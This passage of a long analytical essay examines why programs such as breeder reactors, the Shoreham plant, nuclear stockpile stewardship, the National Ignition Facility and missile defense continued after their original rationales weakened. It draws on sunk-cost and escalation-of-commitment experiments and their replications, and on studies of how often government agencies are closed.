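The United States abandoned its demonstration breeder, a 350-megawatt plant at Clinch River, Tennessee, before finishing it. In 1972 officials estimated it would cost $699 million. Electric utilities promised $257 million plus interest, and the government was to pay nearly all of any overrun. President Carter tried to cancel the plant in 1977, partly because of India's nuclear test and partly because advisers told him the forecasts of nuclear growth were greatly exaggerated. Congress kept funding it, and President Reagan revived the project. By September 1983 $1.7 billion had been spent, and the estimated total had passed $4 billion. According to a study for the conservative Heritage Foundation, uranium would have to cost nearly 18 times as much for breeders to compete. Congress ended the funding that autumn.

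France finished Superphénix, a 1,240-megawatt breeder near Lyon, in 1985, after the uranium shortage it was meant to relieve had disappeared. Sodium leaks, a collapsed roof and legal challenges kept it shut more than half the time, and over its life it produced less than 7 percent of the electricity it could have. In December 1996 its operators shut it down for maintenance and to prepare for research on destroying nuclear waste. A court annulled its license two months later. In June 1997 the new government, the first to include the Green Party, announced that it would abandon the reactor.

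Superphénix generated almost half of its lifetime output in its last year. One good year did not restore the premise of a uranium shortage, though a defender could argue that France gave up just as the reactor began to work. According to Mycle Schneider, who wrote the French chapter of the history, some of the state utility's senior managers had long considered the reactor a costly mistake. Evidence about the shortage had been available for a decade before an election gave opponents the power to act on it.

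Monju, Japan's 280-megawatt prototype, had been running for little more than a year when a sodium leak started a serious fire in December 1995. The operator's attempt to cover up the accident angered the public more than the fire did. Tatsujiro Suzuki's chapter on Japan explains why the government kept the program anyway. The law gave a state corporation the task of developing breeders, and towns near nuclear plants relied on the payments they received for accepting them. Ordinary nuclear plants were also running out of room for used fuel. Sending it for reprocessing relieved the shortage, and the breeder was the official reason for reprocessing. In December 2016, Japan decided to dismantle Monju but kept fast reactors as a long-term goal, even though its target date for commercial breeders had moved back 80 years over the previous 50.

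### Burning waste instead of making fuel

A fast reactor can also destroy plutonium and similar long-lived elements. Engineers turn a breeder into a "burner" by removing the uranium blanket and changing the shape of the core. This gave supporters a use for the same technology even though uranium was plentiful.

In the United States the rationale for breeder technology changed in steps. After Clinch River, scientists at Argonne National Laboratory promoted a new breeder with its own plant for reprocessing fuel. Congress ended that program in 1994 but, as a compromise, kept funding the reprocessing research under the name "actinide recycling project". About ten years later the George W. Bush administration presented the technology as necessary for managing nuclear waste. The Obama administration dropped the plan in 2009. Congress voted on the funding throughout, so the changes were not hidden.

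The waste rationale has some basis, since fast reactors can split elements that ordinary reactors leave behind. But a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 1996 that the costs would be very high and the benefits marginal, and that destroying 99 percent of the material would take hundreds of years of recycling. Waste reduction would have been a weak reason to start a breeder program.

Some facilities never found a second purpose. The Fast Flux Test Facility in Washington State lost its main mission when Congress cancelled Clinch River, yet it ran until 1992. Its supporters then proposed using it to make medical isotopes or tritium for nuclear weapons. Both proposals failed, and in 2010 supporters were still looking for a new use.

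### Russia, India and China

Russia has gone furthest. Its BN-600 reactor has run since 1980 and the larger BN-800 since the mid-2010s, and Russia is also building a lead-cooled fast reactor. The BN-600 had 27 sodium leaks between 1980 and 1997, 14 of which caused fires, but by 2010 it had produced more than 70 percent of its possible output. Von Hippel credits this to the operators' willingness to keep running it despite the fires. Defenders could answer that the reactor's separate bunkers contained the fires as intended. Gennadi Pshakin, who wrote the chapter on Russia, formally dissented from von Hippel's pessimism about breeders' future.

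China has a small experimental reactor and began building two 600-megawatt fast reactors, one in 2017 and the other in 2020. The first appears to have started up in 2023, but China has published little about its operation.

India's rationale has long been energy independence. Officials argue that the country's uranium can support only about 10,000 megawatts of ordinary reactors, so India must breed plutonium and eventually use its thorium. IANS's *Unit-8 of Rajasthan Atomic Power Plant achieves first criticality* (2026) reports that the state operator's fleet will soon reach 9,480 megawatts, close to that limit, although some of the reactors use imported fuel. M. V. Ramana, in the chapter on India, points out that the limit depends on the price of uranium, because more ore becomes worth mining as the price rises. Ramana calculates that, even with optimistic assumptions, India's prototype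 breeder would be competitive only if uranium cost $1,375 a kilogram.

Independence is still a better argument for India than for most countries, since India had great difficulty buying uranium abroad for decades after its 1974 nuclear test. During negotiations with the United States in the 2000s, the head of India's atomic energy department refused to place the breeders under civilian inspection, citing the nuclear deterrent as well as energy security. Ramana's chapter cites an estimate that the prototype could make about 140 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for more than 20 bombs.

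The 500-megawatt prototype was due in 2010, but workers began loading its core only in 2024. *While the World Watched Iran, India Quietly Made a Nuclear Breakthrough* (Pereira, 2026) links a reactor that makes its own fuel to India's "AI-driven future". *India advances clean energy push with world's first nuclear-powered hydrogen production facility* (The Week, 2026) describes a pilot plant that makes hydrogen with heat from an older test breeder. Clean hydrogen and electricity for computing may be worth having, but neither requires breeding plutonium, and an ordinary reactor could also power computers.

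Supporters elsewhere also defend breeder reactors by predicting future success. Green's *The slow death of fast reactors*, a critical article for an anti-nuclear newsletter, quotes the World Nuclear Association's view that fast reactors are "poised to become mainstream". In a discussion on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, *Russia continues sustained fast breeder reactor effort*, a reader relays the argument that decades of failed aircraft came before the Wright brothers' success. Early failures do not prove that a technology is hopeless, but this comparison would excuse any number of failures. The Wright brothers also risked mainly their own money and lives, while the breeder programs had left the world with about 250 tons of separated plutonium by 2010.

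## 1976 to 2012: experiments on sunk costs and counts of agencies that closed

Supporters of the Shuttle and of breeder reactors relied on forecasts, but people also defend programs by pointing to the money already spent. In November 1981 Senator Denton argued that ending the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal on which the government had spent $1.1 billion, would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". By then psychologists were testing whether earlier spending makes people continue, and political scientists had begun counting how often government agencies close. The experiments give fairly good evidence that earlier spending does make people continue, but weaker evidence for the better-known claim that people cling to failing projects because they chose them.

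### Staw's failing division

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the organizational psychologist Barry Staw asked about 240 business students to play an executive at a struggling company. Some of them first gave $10 million to one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Others read that somebody else had already chosen. Half the students then saw five years of results in which the chosen division recovered and the other declined, and the rest saw the reverse. All of them then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

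In Staw's experiment, students who had made the first funding choice themselves put 64.8 percent of the new money (about $13 million) into their division if it had done badly, but 46.0 percent (about $9 million) if it had done well (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, *Escalation Bias*, 1993). The difference was smaller among students who were working from someone else's first choice. Staw concluded that people invest more in a failing decision to justify having made it, and he called this *escalation of commitment*.

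Armstrong and colleagues borrowed Staw's case materials, changed the subject to advertising or product design, and ran seven comparisons with 365 students. In five, students gave less to the division when it had failed, the opposite of Staw's result. On average they reinvested 54 percent after bad news and 55 percent after good news. Armstrong and colleagues also objected that the students in Staw's study could not have worked out the right answer. Those students knew each division's past sales and earnings but not what another dollar would earn there, and a division in trouble might be the one that needs the money.

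A closer replication also failed. Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers, writing in Economics and Business Review (2021), translated Staw's case into Polish and analyzed answers from 365 people. Participants gave more money to successful divisions, and having made the first choice themselves had no detectable effect. The researchers left out the step in which Staw's students explained their first choice in writing. A defender of Staw could argue that writing the explanation commits people, but then the effect is less robust than its reputation suggests.

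Other results are mixed. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists a mixed result from 2022 alongside the failed Polish replication. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, reports partial support for Staw. In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (2021), an economics experiment by Martens and Orzen, participants reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the original investment, so responsibility may matter under narrower conditions than Staw proposed.

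David Sleesman and colleagues reviewed more than 160 studies in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012) and found strong evidence that people escalate their commitment more when they have already spent more money or time. Staw's study did not test this, because it did not vary the amount spent. If journals left out experiments that found no effect, the average effect in the review is too large.

### Theater tickets and an unfinished plane

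In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) described the best-known test of whether past spending affects later decisions. They had the Ohio University Theater charge its first 60 season-ticket buyers one of three prices at random: the normal $15, $13 or $8. They left out six people who were buying as couples. Once the buyers had their tickets, the price they had paid should not have affected whether a play was worth the trip.

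| Price paid | Buyers | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

People who had paid full price used about a quarter more tickets in the first half of the season, but this evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. The overall analysis found no significant effect of price. The difference was significant only in planned comparisons for the first half, which used one-sided tests. A $2 discount also reduced attendance as much as a $7 discount, which is odd if people respond to the size of the sunk cost. The effect disappeared by the second half of the season. Pooled results from 98 measurements support the idea that the effect fades, at least for decisions about using something people have already bought.

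In a questionnaire, Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline that had spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90 percent complete, a rival began selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the rest of the research money to finish. When the company had not yet spent anything on the project and an employee proposed building such a plane with its last $1 million, 10 of 60 agreed.

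The second group may have doubted that $1 million could buy a decent plane, so the researchers raised the sum to $10 million for a third group. Again, 10 of 60 agreed. Still, paying $10 million for a new plane is a worse bargain than paying $1 million to complete one, so some of the 41 may have been comparing remaining costs, as an economist would advise, although finishing a plane that nobody is likely to buy is hard to defend.

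In a cleaner test, reported in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work at a task to earn a lottery ticket, then offered to swap it for a clearly better one. Still, 23 percent kept the old ticket. People's tendency to overvalue what they own accounted for only about a third of the effect. Sunk costs therefore sway a minority of people, at least when the better option is obvious.

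### Four explanations

The remedy depends on why managers continue a program. If they are trying to justify themselves, the organization can give the next decision to somebody else, but if they mainly fear for their careers, it would do better to protect managers who report failure.

Self-justification cannot fully explain the sunk cost effect. Arkes and Blumer rewrote the plane story so that the money belonged to "Acme Airlines" and the student was only an observer. The share in favor of finishing the plane fell from 85 to 64 percent. But when Acme had spent nothing, only 2 of 37 students wanted it to build the plane, so most of the effect remained even when students had no personal responsibility for the spending.

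Loss framing could explain why sunk costs might also sway bystanders. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of risky choices, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Suppose a gain or loss feels as large as the square root of its amount in millions of dollars. A director who has lost $9 million can spend $1 million more on a product that will bring in $10 million if it works. Stopping feels like −3. Failing would bring the loss to $10 million, which feels only slightly worse at −3.16, while success would cancel the loss. The director will therefore gamble if the chance of success is above about 5 percent. Somebody with no earlier loss would either gain $9 million, which feels like +3, or lose $1 million, which feels like −1, and so will want a chance of at least 25 percent. On money alone,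 both should go ahead if the chance is above 10 percent.

Prospect theory explains Arkes and Blumer's frozen-dinner experiment less well. They asked students to imagine having heated two identical dinners, one bought on sale for $3 and the other at the full price of $5. A guest had cancelled, so one dinner had to be thrown away. Most students had no preference, but 21 would eat the $5 dinner and only 2 the $3 one. Neither choice could recover any money or involved a gamble, so those who chose the $5 dinner probably felt that throwing it away would be more wasteful. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three later studies of this motive and replicated the results of two.

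People who have already spent money on a project also become more optimistic about it. Students whose imaginary airline had paid for most of its plane put its chance of financial success at 41 percent, compared with 34 percent among students whose airline had spent nothing. The optimism could be a cause of continuing or an excuse for it. In *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, Arkes and Hutzel told some participants the project's exact chance of success. These participants still favored continuing when money had been spent, so the effect does not require inflated forecasts. An independent forecaster would have corrected the Shuttle's flight forecasts, but might have changed fewer minds than one would hope.

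Laboratory experiments on students don't put their careers at risk, so the best evidence about career risk comes from workplaces. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput (1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years and found that they were more likely to admit and write off bad loans after senior managers had left. Career risk and self-justification explain this equally well, since a new manager's reputation and self-image aren't tied to the old loans.

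The evidence for remedies is limited. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested two in a working organization in 1989. They found conditional support for separating responsibility for the first decision from responsibility for later ones, but none for reducing the risk attached to failure. Another proposal is to hold managers accountable for how they decide instead of how things turn out, but FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records a failed attempt to replicate the 1992 experiment behind it. Education may not help much either. When Arkes and Blumer asked students to choose between a $100 ski trip and a $50 one that they expected to enjoy more, about a third chose the expensive trip, whether or not they had studied economics.

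### When persistence is rational

Economists reply that persistence that looks irrational is often rational. Preston McAfee and colleagues argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010) that past spending can carry information, affect a reputation or limit what someone can still afford. For example, if buses come every 30 minutes and you have waited 20, the next one is at most ten minutes away, so it makes sense to stay even if you would not have been willing to wait 30. But a long wait may also mean that the route has been cancelled. Similarly, fifteen years without a nuclear aircraft might have meant that engineers were close, or that the idea would never work.

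Continuing a program can protect a government's reputation or a manager's. A government that finishes what it starts will find contractors and allies readier to commit themselves, which benefits the country. But a manager who drops a project reveals that it was a poor choice. Chandra Kanodia, Robert Bushman and John Dickhaut (1989) showed in a formal model that if nobody else can see the information that favors stopping, such a manager may rationally continue, which benefits only the manager.

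Option value is the value of being able to decide later, with better information. Suppose a half-built reactor needs another $400 million to finish. It will be worth $600 million if uranium becomes scarce, which has a 40 percent chance, and $100 million otherwise. Its expected worth is $300 million, so finishing now has an expected loss of $100 million. But suppose guarding the site for a year costs $20 million, and by then the owner will know whether uranium will be scarce. Waiting, and finishing only if it will be, has an expected value of $60 million (40 percent of $200 million, minus the $20 million for guarding the site). Cancelling would give up that chance if a restart were impossible.

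This argument supports a cheap pause more often than full-speed construction. Kennedy's decision to build only a few B-70 prototypes is a fair example, though they were not very cheap. The owner must also consider the risk to neighbors during the pause, which is small near an empty reactor building but much larger near a laboratory that still handles live virus.

### From students to large programs

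Most of the experiments asked one person to make one decision in a few minutes, with imaginary money and no risk to anyone outside the room. A large program has many decision-makers, who can correct or reinforce one another's mistakes, and its budget comes up for review every year. We therefore cannot use the laboratory results to predict how long a program will continue after its rationale disappears, or to determine whether sunk costs explain any particular case. The results do show that a weak argument can feel strong once money has been spent, even to people with no stake in it, which is a good reason to be suspicious when officials cite past spending. But Senator Denton may have had other reasons for wanting the canal and used the sunk-cost argument because he thought it would persuade his colleagues.

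Some people have tried to exploit the sunk cost bias. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who advised starting new plants before opponents noticed. By the time they challenged a license, he said, "we'll have a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground", and nobody in their right mind would stop construction. He turned out to be wrong about a plant that a utility was then building on Long Island, New York.

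### Shoreham, 1966 to 1989

The Long Island Lighting Company announced the Shoreham nuclear plant in 1966, expecting demand for electricity to keep growing fast. It abandoned the plant in 1989, after spending about 75 times the original estimate, without having sold any electricity from it. In *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (1993), Jerry Ross and Barry Staw used Shoreham to study how the reasons for persisting change over a project's life. In outline, the history fits their four kinds of force like this:

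| Period | Cost | What mainly kept the plant going |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 to 1973 | $65–75 million expected at the announcement | Project: growing demand and the promise of cheap nuclear power |
| 1973 to 1979 | Near $2 billion by the end of the decade | Psychological and social: managers had publicly committed themselves and treated setbacks as temporary |
| 1980 to 1988 | More than $4 billion by 1985 | Institutional: the company's survival depended on the plant, and federal officials and the nuclear industry supported it |
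| 1989 | About $5.5 billion | The company agreed to close it |

The periods overlap, and a historian who already knows the theory can probably find some of each force in any year. Escalation was also only one cause of the growth in cost. Regulators demanded design changes, especially after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and interest on borrowed money grew with each delay.

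Ignoring sunk costs would not necessarily have saved the company. A manager in 1979 who disregarded the $2 billion and considered only the cost of finishing could reasonably have continued if he believed the company's estimate of that cost. But the estimates came from people who wanted to finish, and they kept proving too low. Comparing remaining costs with remaining benefits is reliable only when the forecasts are accurate.

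The $4 billion spent on Shoreham was also not entirely sunk for the company. A regulated utility earns its return by charging customers for plants it has put into service, so the company could hope to recover much of the money if Shoreham opened. If it cancelled the plant, its shareholders might have to bear the loss. For society, the money was gone whether or not the plant opened. A laboratory subject who honors a sunk cost is making a mistake, but the company's managers may have understood their incentives very well.

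After Three Mile Island, federal rules required an emergency plan for the area around each nuclear plant. In February 1983 Suffolk County, where the Shoreham plant stood, concluded that it could not evacuate residents safely and refused to take part in a plan. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. Unlike neighbors of a secret weapons laboratory, the people exposed to the risk had a local government able to obstruct the work.

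Their opposition alone did not end the project. The company nearly went bankrupt in 1984, and a new chairman, William Catacosinos, cut costs but continued to fight for the plant, which ran at low power in tests from 1985. In 1989 the company agreed to hand Shoreham to the state for one dollar, in return for rate increases and other financial help that let it survive. The project could end once stopping it would no longer ruin the people who had to agree. Long Island's customers paid for much of this rescue through their electricity bills.

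By 1989, the case for closing the plant was less clear. Construction was over, and federal regulators granted a full operating license that April. Judged only on remaining costs, a finished plant is much easier to defend than a half-finished one. The case for closing depended on the danger to people who might be unable to evacuate, which the company had never included in its estimates.

### How often agencies end

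In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman tried to measure how common persistence is in the federal government. He listed 175 organizations that existed in 1923 within what became ten cabinet departments, and checked which still existed in 1973. He found that 148 did, or 85 percent, which implies that about one in 300 ended each year.

David Lewis reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002). He followed federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 62 percent had ended. If the government created the agencies at an even pace, about one in 21 ended each year, roughly 14 times Kaufman's rate.

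Much of the gap could come from how the studies chose their agencies. If a government creates two agencies a year, one permanent and one that closes after four years, a census in year 50 will find 50 permanent agencies and 4 temporary ones. By year 100, only 4 of those 54 will have closed, or 7 percent. But a study that follows all 100 agencies created after year 50 will find that 46 have closed by year 100. Kaufman's method resembles the census. It missed every agency created after 1923 that closed before 1973, and his starting list favored agencies that had already proved durable.

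The death rate also depends on what counts as a death. Kaufman counted an organization as alive through changes of name, department and even function, as long as the unit stayed intact, while Lewis counted some reorganizations as endings. In the imaginary government, suppose that 16 of the newer permanent agencies get new names and new parent departments while their staff keep working. Counting these as dead raises the death rate from 46 to 62 percent. The 16 is chosen to match Lewis's figure, and the real share of such reorganizations may be quite different, but the example shows how a count of closures can include work that never stopped. Kaufman noticed the same problem on a smaller scale, since other units had taken over the activities of most of his 27 dead organizations.

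Lewis's method is better for testing whether agencies are immortal, because it includes the short-lived ones. He also found that an agency was more likely to be closed when political opponents of the government that created it came to power. Superphénix, which closed after an election, fits this pattern.

Neither count measures what matters most here, the share of risky programs that stop within a few years of losing their founding rationale. Lewis and Kaufman did not check whether each agency still had its founding rationale, and many of the surviving agencies presumably still had useful work to do. Kaufman also left out the Defense Department. An agency and its programs can also end at different times. NASA continued after the Shuttle ended, and the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons laboratories continued under new owners after Congress abolished the commission in 1974.

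## 1989 to 2026: weapons laboratories, missile defense and big science after the Cold War

Between the fall of the Berlin Wall in November 1989 and the breakup of the Soviet Union in December 1991, the United States lost the rival that its bomb designers, missile defense engineers and space station planners had cited as a reason for their work. The nuclear weapons laboratories kept their budgets after test explosions ended, and presidents justified missile defense by citing a series of smaller enemies. In June 1993 the House of Representatives spared a space station by one vote and a day later voted to end a giant particle accelerator. Because these programs lost a premise at about the same time, they are easier to compare than most, though they differed in cost, management and support in Congress.

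### Weapons laboratories without weapons tests

Three laboratories were responsible for American nuclear weapons. Los Alamos had designed the first atomic bombs, Lawrence Livermore was its rival, and Sandia specialized in weapons engineering. During the Cold War the United States built about 70,000 warheads of more than 70 types and carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush halted production of new warheads and signed a bill that paused testing for nine months. President Clinton extended the pause in July 1993 and promised to find other ways to maintain confidence in the weapons.

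The laboratories had therefore lost their main activity, designing and testing new warheads. But the United States still had about 11,000 warheads and Russia had thousands too, so the broader rationale for a US nuclear deterrent remained.

Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl (2016), in *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship*, describe how the laboratories found a replacement, *stockpile stewardship*. It means using simulations and experiments, without nuclear explosions, to judge whether old warheads still work. Victor Reis, who ran the Energy Department's weapons programs, developed the plan with six leaders from the three laboratories. In a modern warhead, ordinary explosives squeeze a plutonium core, or "pit", until it starts a chain reaction. X-rays from the resulting nuclear explosion then set off a second stage, in which fusion takes place. Los Alamos takes X-ray images of mock pits as they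 implode. In Nevada, researchers compress real plutonium in amounts too small to sustain a chain reaction. Livermore uses lasers to study the physics of fusion. Computer models combine the results. In 1993, the planners thought this would require computers 10,000 times as fast as the best then available.

The plan gave each laboratory a major new project and would cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years, about the same as the testing program, so there would be "no so-called peace dividend". The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* puts the budget at $4.5 billion a year at first and more than $8 billion later. Inflation accounts for part of the increase, but the stockpile also fell to fewer than 5,000 warheads over the same period, so yearly spending per warhead rose from about $400,000 to at least $1.6 million. The laboratories can reasonably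 argue that understanding a type of warhead costs much the same however many copies exist, but if so, disarmament gives Congress little reason to cut the budget.

The weapons laboratories lost people at first. The Los Alamos Study Group, which opposes their weapons work, estimates that about a third of the weapons designers left between 1989 and 1994 and that about 80 percent of production facilities closed.

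### Did the warheads need so much care?

In 1993 the laboratories had good reasons to worry about the warheads. People had been making plutonium metal for only about 50 years, and nobody knew how it would age. Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made pits, was closing, and the experts who had worked on underground tests would soon retire. Many scientists expected helium from radioactive decay to collect in large voids and weaken the pits. Researchers studied old plutonium from the stockpile and samples they had aged artificially by adding a faster-decaying form of the metal. They found no such voids. In 2006 Los Alamos and Livermore estimated that pits in most types of warhead would last 85 years or more.

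This result counts against the suspicion that the laboratories were inventing problems, since a worse result would have brought them more work. It also made the program less urgent, but stewardship continued beyond its planned ten years. Reis and colleagues, all Energy Department officials, say plutonium aging will need study for many more years because nobody has complete data on how an old pit behaves when explosives compress it.

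The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who did fieldwork among Livermore's weapons scientists, reports in *Nuclear Rites* that many were Christians who firmly believed their work was moral, and that a number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. He interpreted nuclear tests partly as rituals through which young designers earned their standing and the whole laboratory gained confidence in its weapons. Reis and colleagues, writing from inside the program, similarly call the tests "final exams" for scientists as well as warheads. If Gusterson is right, the laboratories would have wanted demanding new experiments after 1992 whether or not the warheads needed them, which his fieldwork cannot establish.

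Some people had hoped the laboratories would turn to civilian work. A project summary in Grantome, a database of research grants, says conversion was "largely stillborn" by 1996. It attributes this to both the laboratories' own culture and a lack of enthusiasm in Congress and the executive branch.

Critics also saw stewardship as a political concession to win support for a treaty banning all nuclear tests. Clinton wanted the treaty, and senators were unlikely to accept it if the laboratories' directors said the arsenal would decay. When he endorsed a complete ban in August 1995, he cited the directors' assurance that stewardship could replace testing. "The Stockpile Stewardship Charade" (Mello, Lichterman and Weida, 1999), published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that liberal arms controllers tolerated this bargain for the sake of the treaty. According to the article, production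 plants in three other states joined the program partly because the Energy Department needed those states' votes in Congress.

The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999. Former officials including Henry Kissinger had warned that nobody had yet made the scientific case for maintaining warheads indefinitely without tests. Stockpile stewardship still had a technical purpose after the vote because the United States was still not testing.

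This change of rationale was more open than most. The president ordered a review, outside advisers examined the plan, and Congress wrote the policy into law. But the plan's designers came from the institutions it would fund. The law also required the department to preserve the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons. This made keeping the experts a purpose in its own right, which is unlikely ever to lapse.

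### A laser for weapons, energy and science

Livermore's new project was the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a building the size of three football fields. It fires 192 laser beams into a small metal container, producing X-rays that crush a capsule of hydrogen until some of the nuclei fuse. *Ignition* means the fusion releases more energy than the lasers delivered. Supporters gave three reasons for building NIF: its experiments resemble part of what happens inside a warhead, might lead to fusion power plants, and recreate conditions that interest astrophysicists. Estimates of its cost range from $3.5 billion to more than $5 billion, the latter from NRDC's *Background on the National Ignition Facility (NIF) Project*.

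By 2012 the lasers had not achieved ignition, and people disagreed about the facility's original purpose. Physics Today's *Nature contradicts key officials concerning National Ignition Facility’s original mission* (2012) describes the dispute. *Nature* reported that the laboratory was shifting from fusion energy to warheads, and the journal's editors wrote of "repurposing" the laser. But the head of the nuclear weapons agency and Livermore's director had just told the *New York Times* that energy had "never been its primary purpose". Stephen Dean, who led a group promoting fusion power, later told FYI, a science policy news service, that the department's justification had moved from ignition toward weapons.

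The officials were right about who paid for the laser. *Experts Clash on Value of National Ignition*, an article about two assessments of the project, calls civilian power an "oft-stated secondary justification" and says the project was funded because of stewardship. *Nature*'s editors were also right about how Livermore had promoted the laser to the public. When a program has several rationales from the start, its managers can emphasize a different one after a failure and truthfully say it was one of the original reasons.

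When the laboratories planned NIF, their best computer models suggested that ignition was feasible. The models underestimated how much tiny flaws and a plastic support only 110 nanometers thick would distort the capsule. After the failure, a critic could fairly ask how far to trust similar models of warheads. The laboratories could answer that they check those models against data from past nuclear tests, and that NIF exists partly to expose such errors.

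Stephen Bodner, a former director of the Navy's laser fusion program, wondered in Physics Today's *NIF's Value Questioned, Affirmed* whether ambitious scientists would make unnecessary changes to nuclear weapons to justify the laser's cost. In the same exchange, Moses (2001) replied for the laboratory that review committees had heard Bodner's concerns and continued to support the project. That did not fully answer him, because a committee can approve a laser without controlling what its users later recommend for warheads.

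NIF achieved ignition in December 2022, producing 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from about 2.05 megajoules of laser light. Anyone who concluded in 2012 that ignition was out of reach would have been wrong. NIF produced 5.2 megajoules in February 2024 and a record 8.6 megajoules on April 7, 2025, 4.13 times the laser energy delivered, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). But the lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules of electricity for each shot, so the record shot returned about 3 percent of the electricity used, and a power plant is still far away.

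The National Ignition Facility's official purpose in 2026 is to support the nuclear weapons stockpile. Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, reports the first high-yield experiment for modernizing warheads, as well as damage to the laser's optics that has temporarily limited its energy. In April, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency approved a more powerful version of the laser to help assess and modernize the country's warheads (NNSA, 2026).

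### Missile defense gets a new enemy

On March 23, 1983, President Reagan asked scientists to find a way of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars, to study lasers, interceptors and other ways of destroying missiles in flight. Its purpose has changed several times:

| Date | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| March 1983 | Make nuclear missiles useless |
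| 1987 | Destroy enough Soviet warheads that Moscow could not rely on a first strike |
| January 1991 | Protect the United States, its troops and its allies against limited strikes from any source |
| May 1993 | Give priority to protecting troops and allies from shorter-range missiles |
| 1999 to 2004 | Protect the whole country against a few missiles from "rogue states" such as North Korea |
| January 2025 | Protect the country against missiles and other aerial attacks from any enemy, including Russia and China |

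The retreat from Reagan's goal of a complete shield began while the Soviet Union still existed, because the goal looked unachievable. But a technology that fails at its founding purpose can be fairly useful for a smaller one. Suppose a defense has a 90 percent chance of destroying each warhead, independent of the others. If the Soviet Union launched 1,000 warheads, about 100 would get through. If a small country launched five, the defense would have a 59 percent chance of stopping them all.

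Events also supported the smaller purpose of defending against a limited attack. Iraq fired missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991, and North Korea launched a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998. Congress made a national defense against limited attack official policy in 1999, and the Army installed the first interceptors in Alaska in 2004. North Korea tested missiles able to reach the United States in 2017, so the threat grew after officials adopted it as the new rationale. Presidents and Congress announced most of these changes openly, but they did not always consider the risk that rivals would respond by building more weapons. In 2018 President Putin presented several new Russian nuclear weapons as an answer to American missile defenses.

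Cost estimates for missile defense changed with its purpose. In 1988 the Pentagon put the first phase of the Soviet-era system at $69 billion. In 2000 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a defense against rogue states would cost about $49 billion through 2015. President Trump's program, Golden Dome, is nearly as ambitious as Reagan's. The administration first priced it at $175 billion and later at $185 billion. In May 2026 the Budget Office estimated that such a shield could cost as much as $1.2 trillion over 20 years (Novelly, 2026, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*). An American Enterprise Institute analysis put the cost at $3.6 trillion over the same period (Wilkins, 2026, *There’s Not Enough Money in the World for Trump’s Golden Dome*). Such estimates are not directly comparable because they assume different systems, as *The Pentagon Says Golden Dome Costs $185 Billion*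 (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) cautions about the first two figures.

Most of the uncertainty comes from interceptors in orbit. They keep moving around the Earth in low orbits, so only a few are near any launch site when a missile takes off, and modern solid-fuel missiles finish burning within minutes. Wilkins cites an American Physical Society panel's estimate that stopping one such missile would take 1,600 or more interceptors. *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (Albon, 2025) reports analysts' view that cheaper rockets would help only a little because the interceptors account for most of the cost.

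In August 2026 General Guetlein, who was in charge of Golden Dome, said that 90 percent of the program's funding was already obligated (*Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says*, Aerospace America, 2026). He also warned that the program would probably end without more money (*Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*, Aviation Week). In October senior senators were still questioning whether the shield would work and what it would cost.

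### One vote for the station, 130 against the collider

President Reagan proposed a space station in 1984, when the Soviet Union had been operating stations for more than a decade. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists wrote in December 1993 that the American station was meant to demonstrate the superiority and unity of the Western alliance, and that the end of the Cold War had left the station "bereft of apparent rationale" (Pike, in *Ralpha*). Its supporters then promised scientific and commercial benefits, but few scientists gave it a high priority.

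The Superconducting Super Collider was a planned particle accelerator in an 87-kilometer ring under Waxahachie, Texas. Physicists wanted to smash protons together at 40 trillion electron volts, mainly to find out why particles have mass. The Reagan administration had approved it to restore American leadership in a field where Europe was catching up. Because its main rival was Europe, the Soviet collapse removed its rationale less directly than the station's. Congress's willingness to pay for national prestige changed more than the rationale did.

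On June 23, 1993, the House rejected an amendment to end the space station by 216 votes to 215. George Brown, one of the station's leading supporters, had expected a margin of nearly 20 votes, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993), and lawmakers blamed the close result on budget cutting and more than 100 new members. The next day the House voted 280 to 150 to end the Superconducting Super Collider. FYI's *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993) reports that the House had also voted against the collider in 1992, by 232 to 181, before the Senate saved it.

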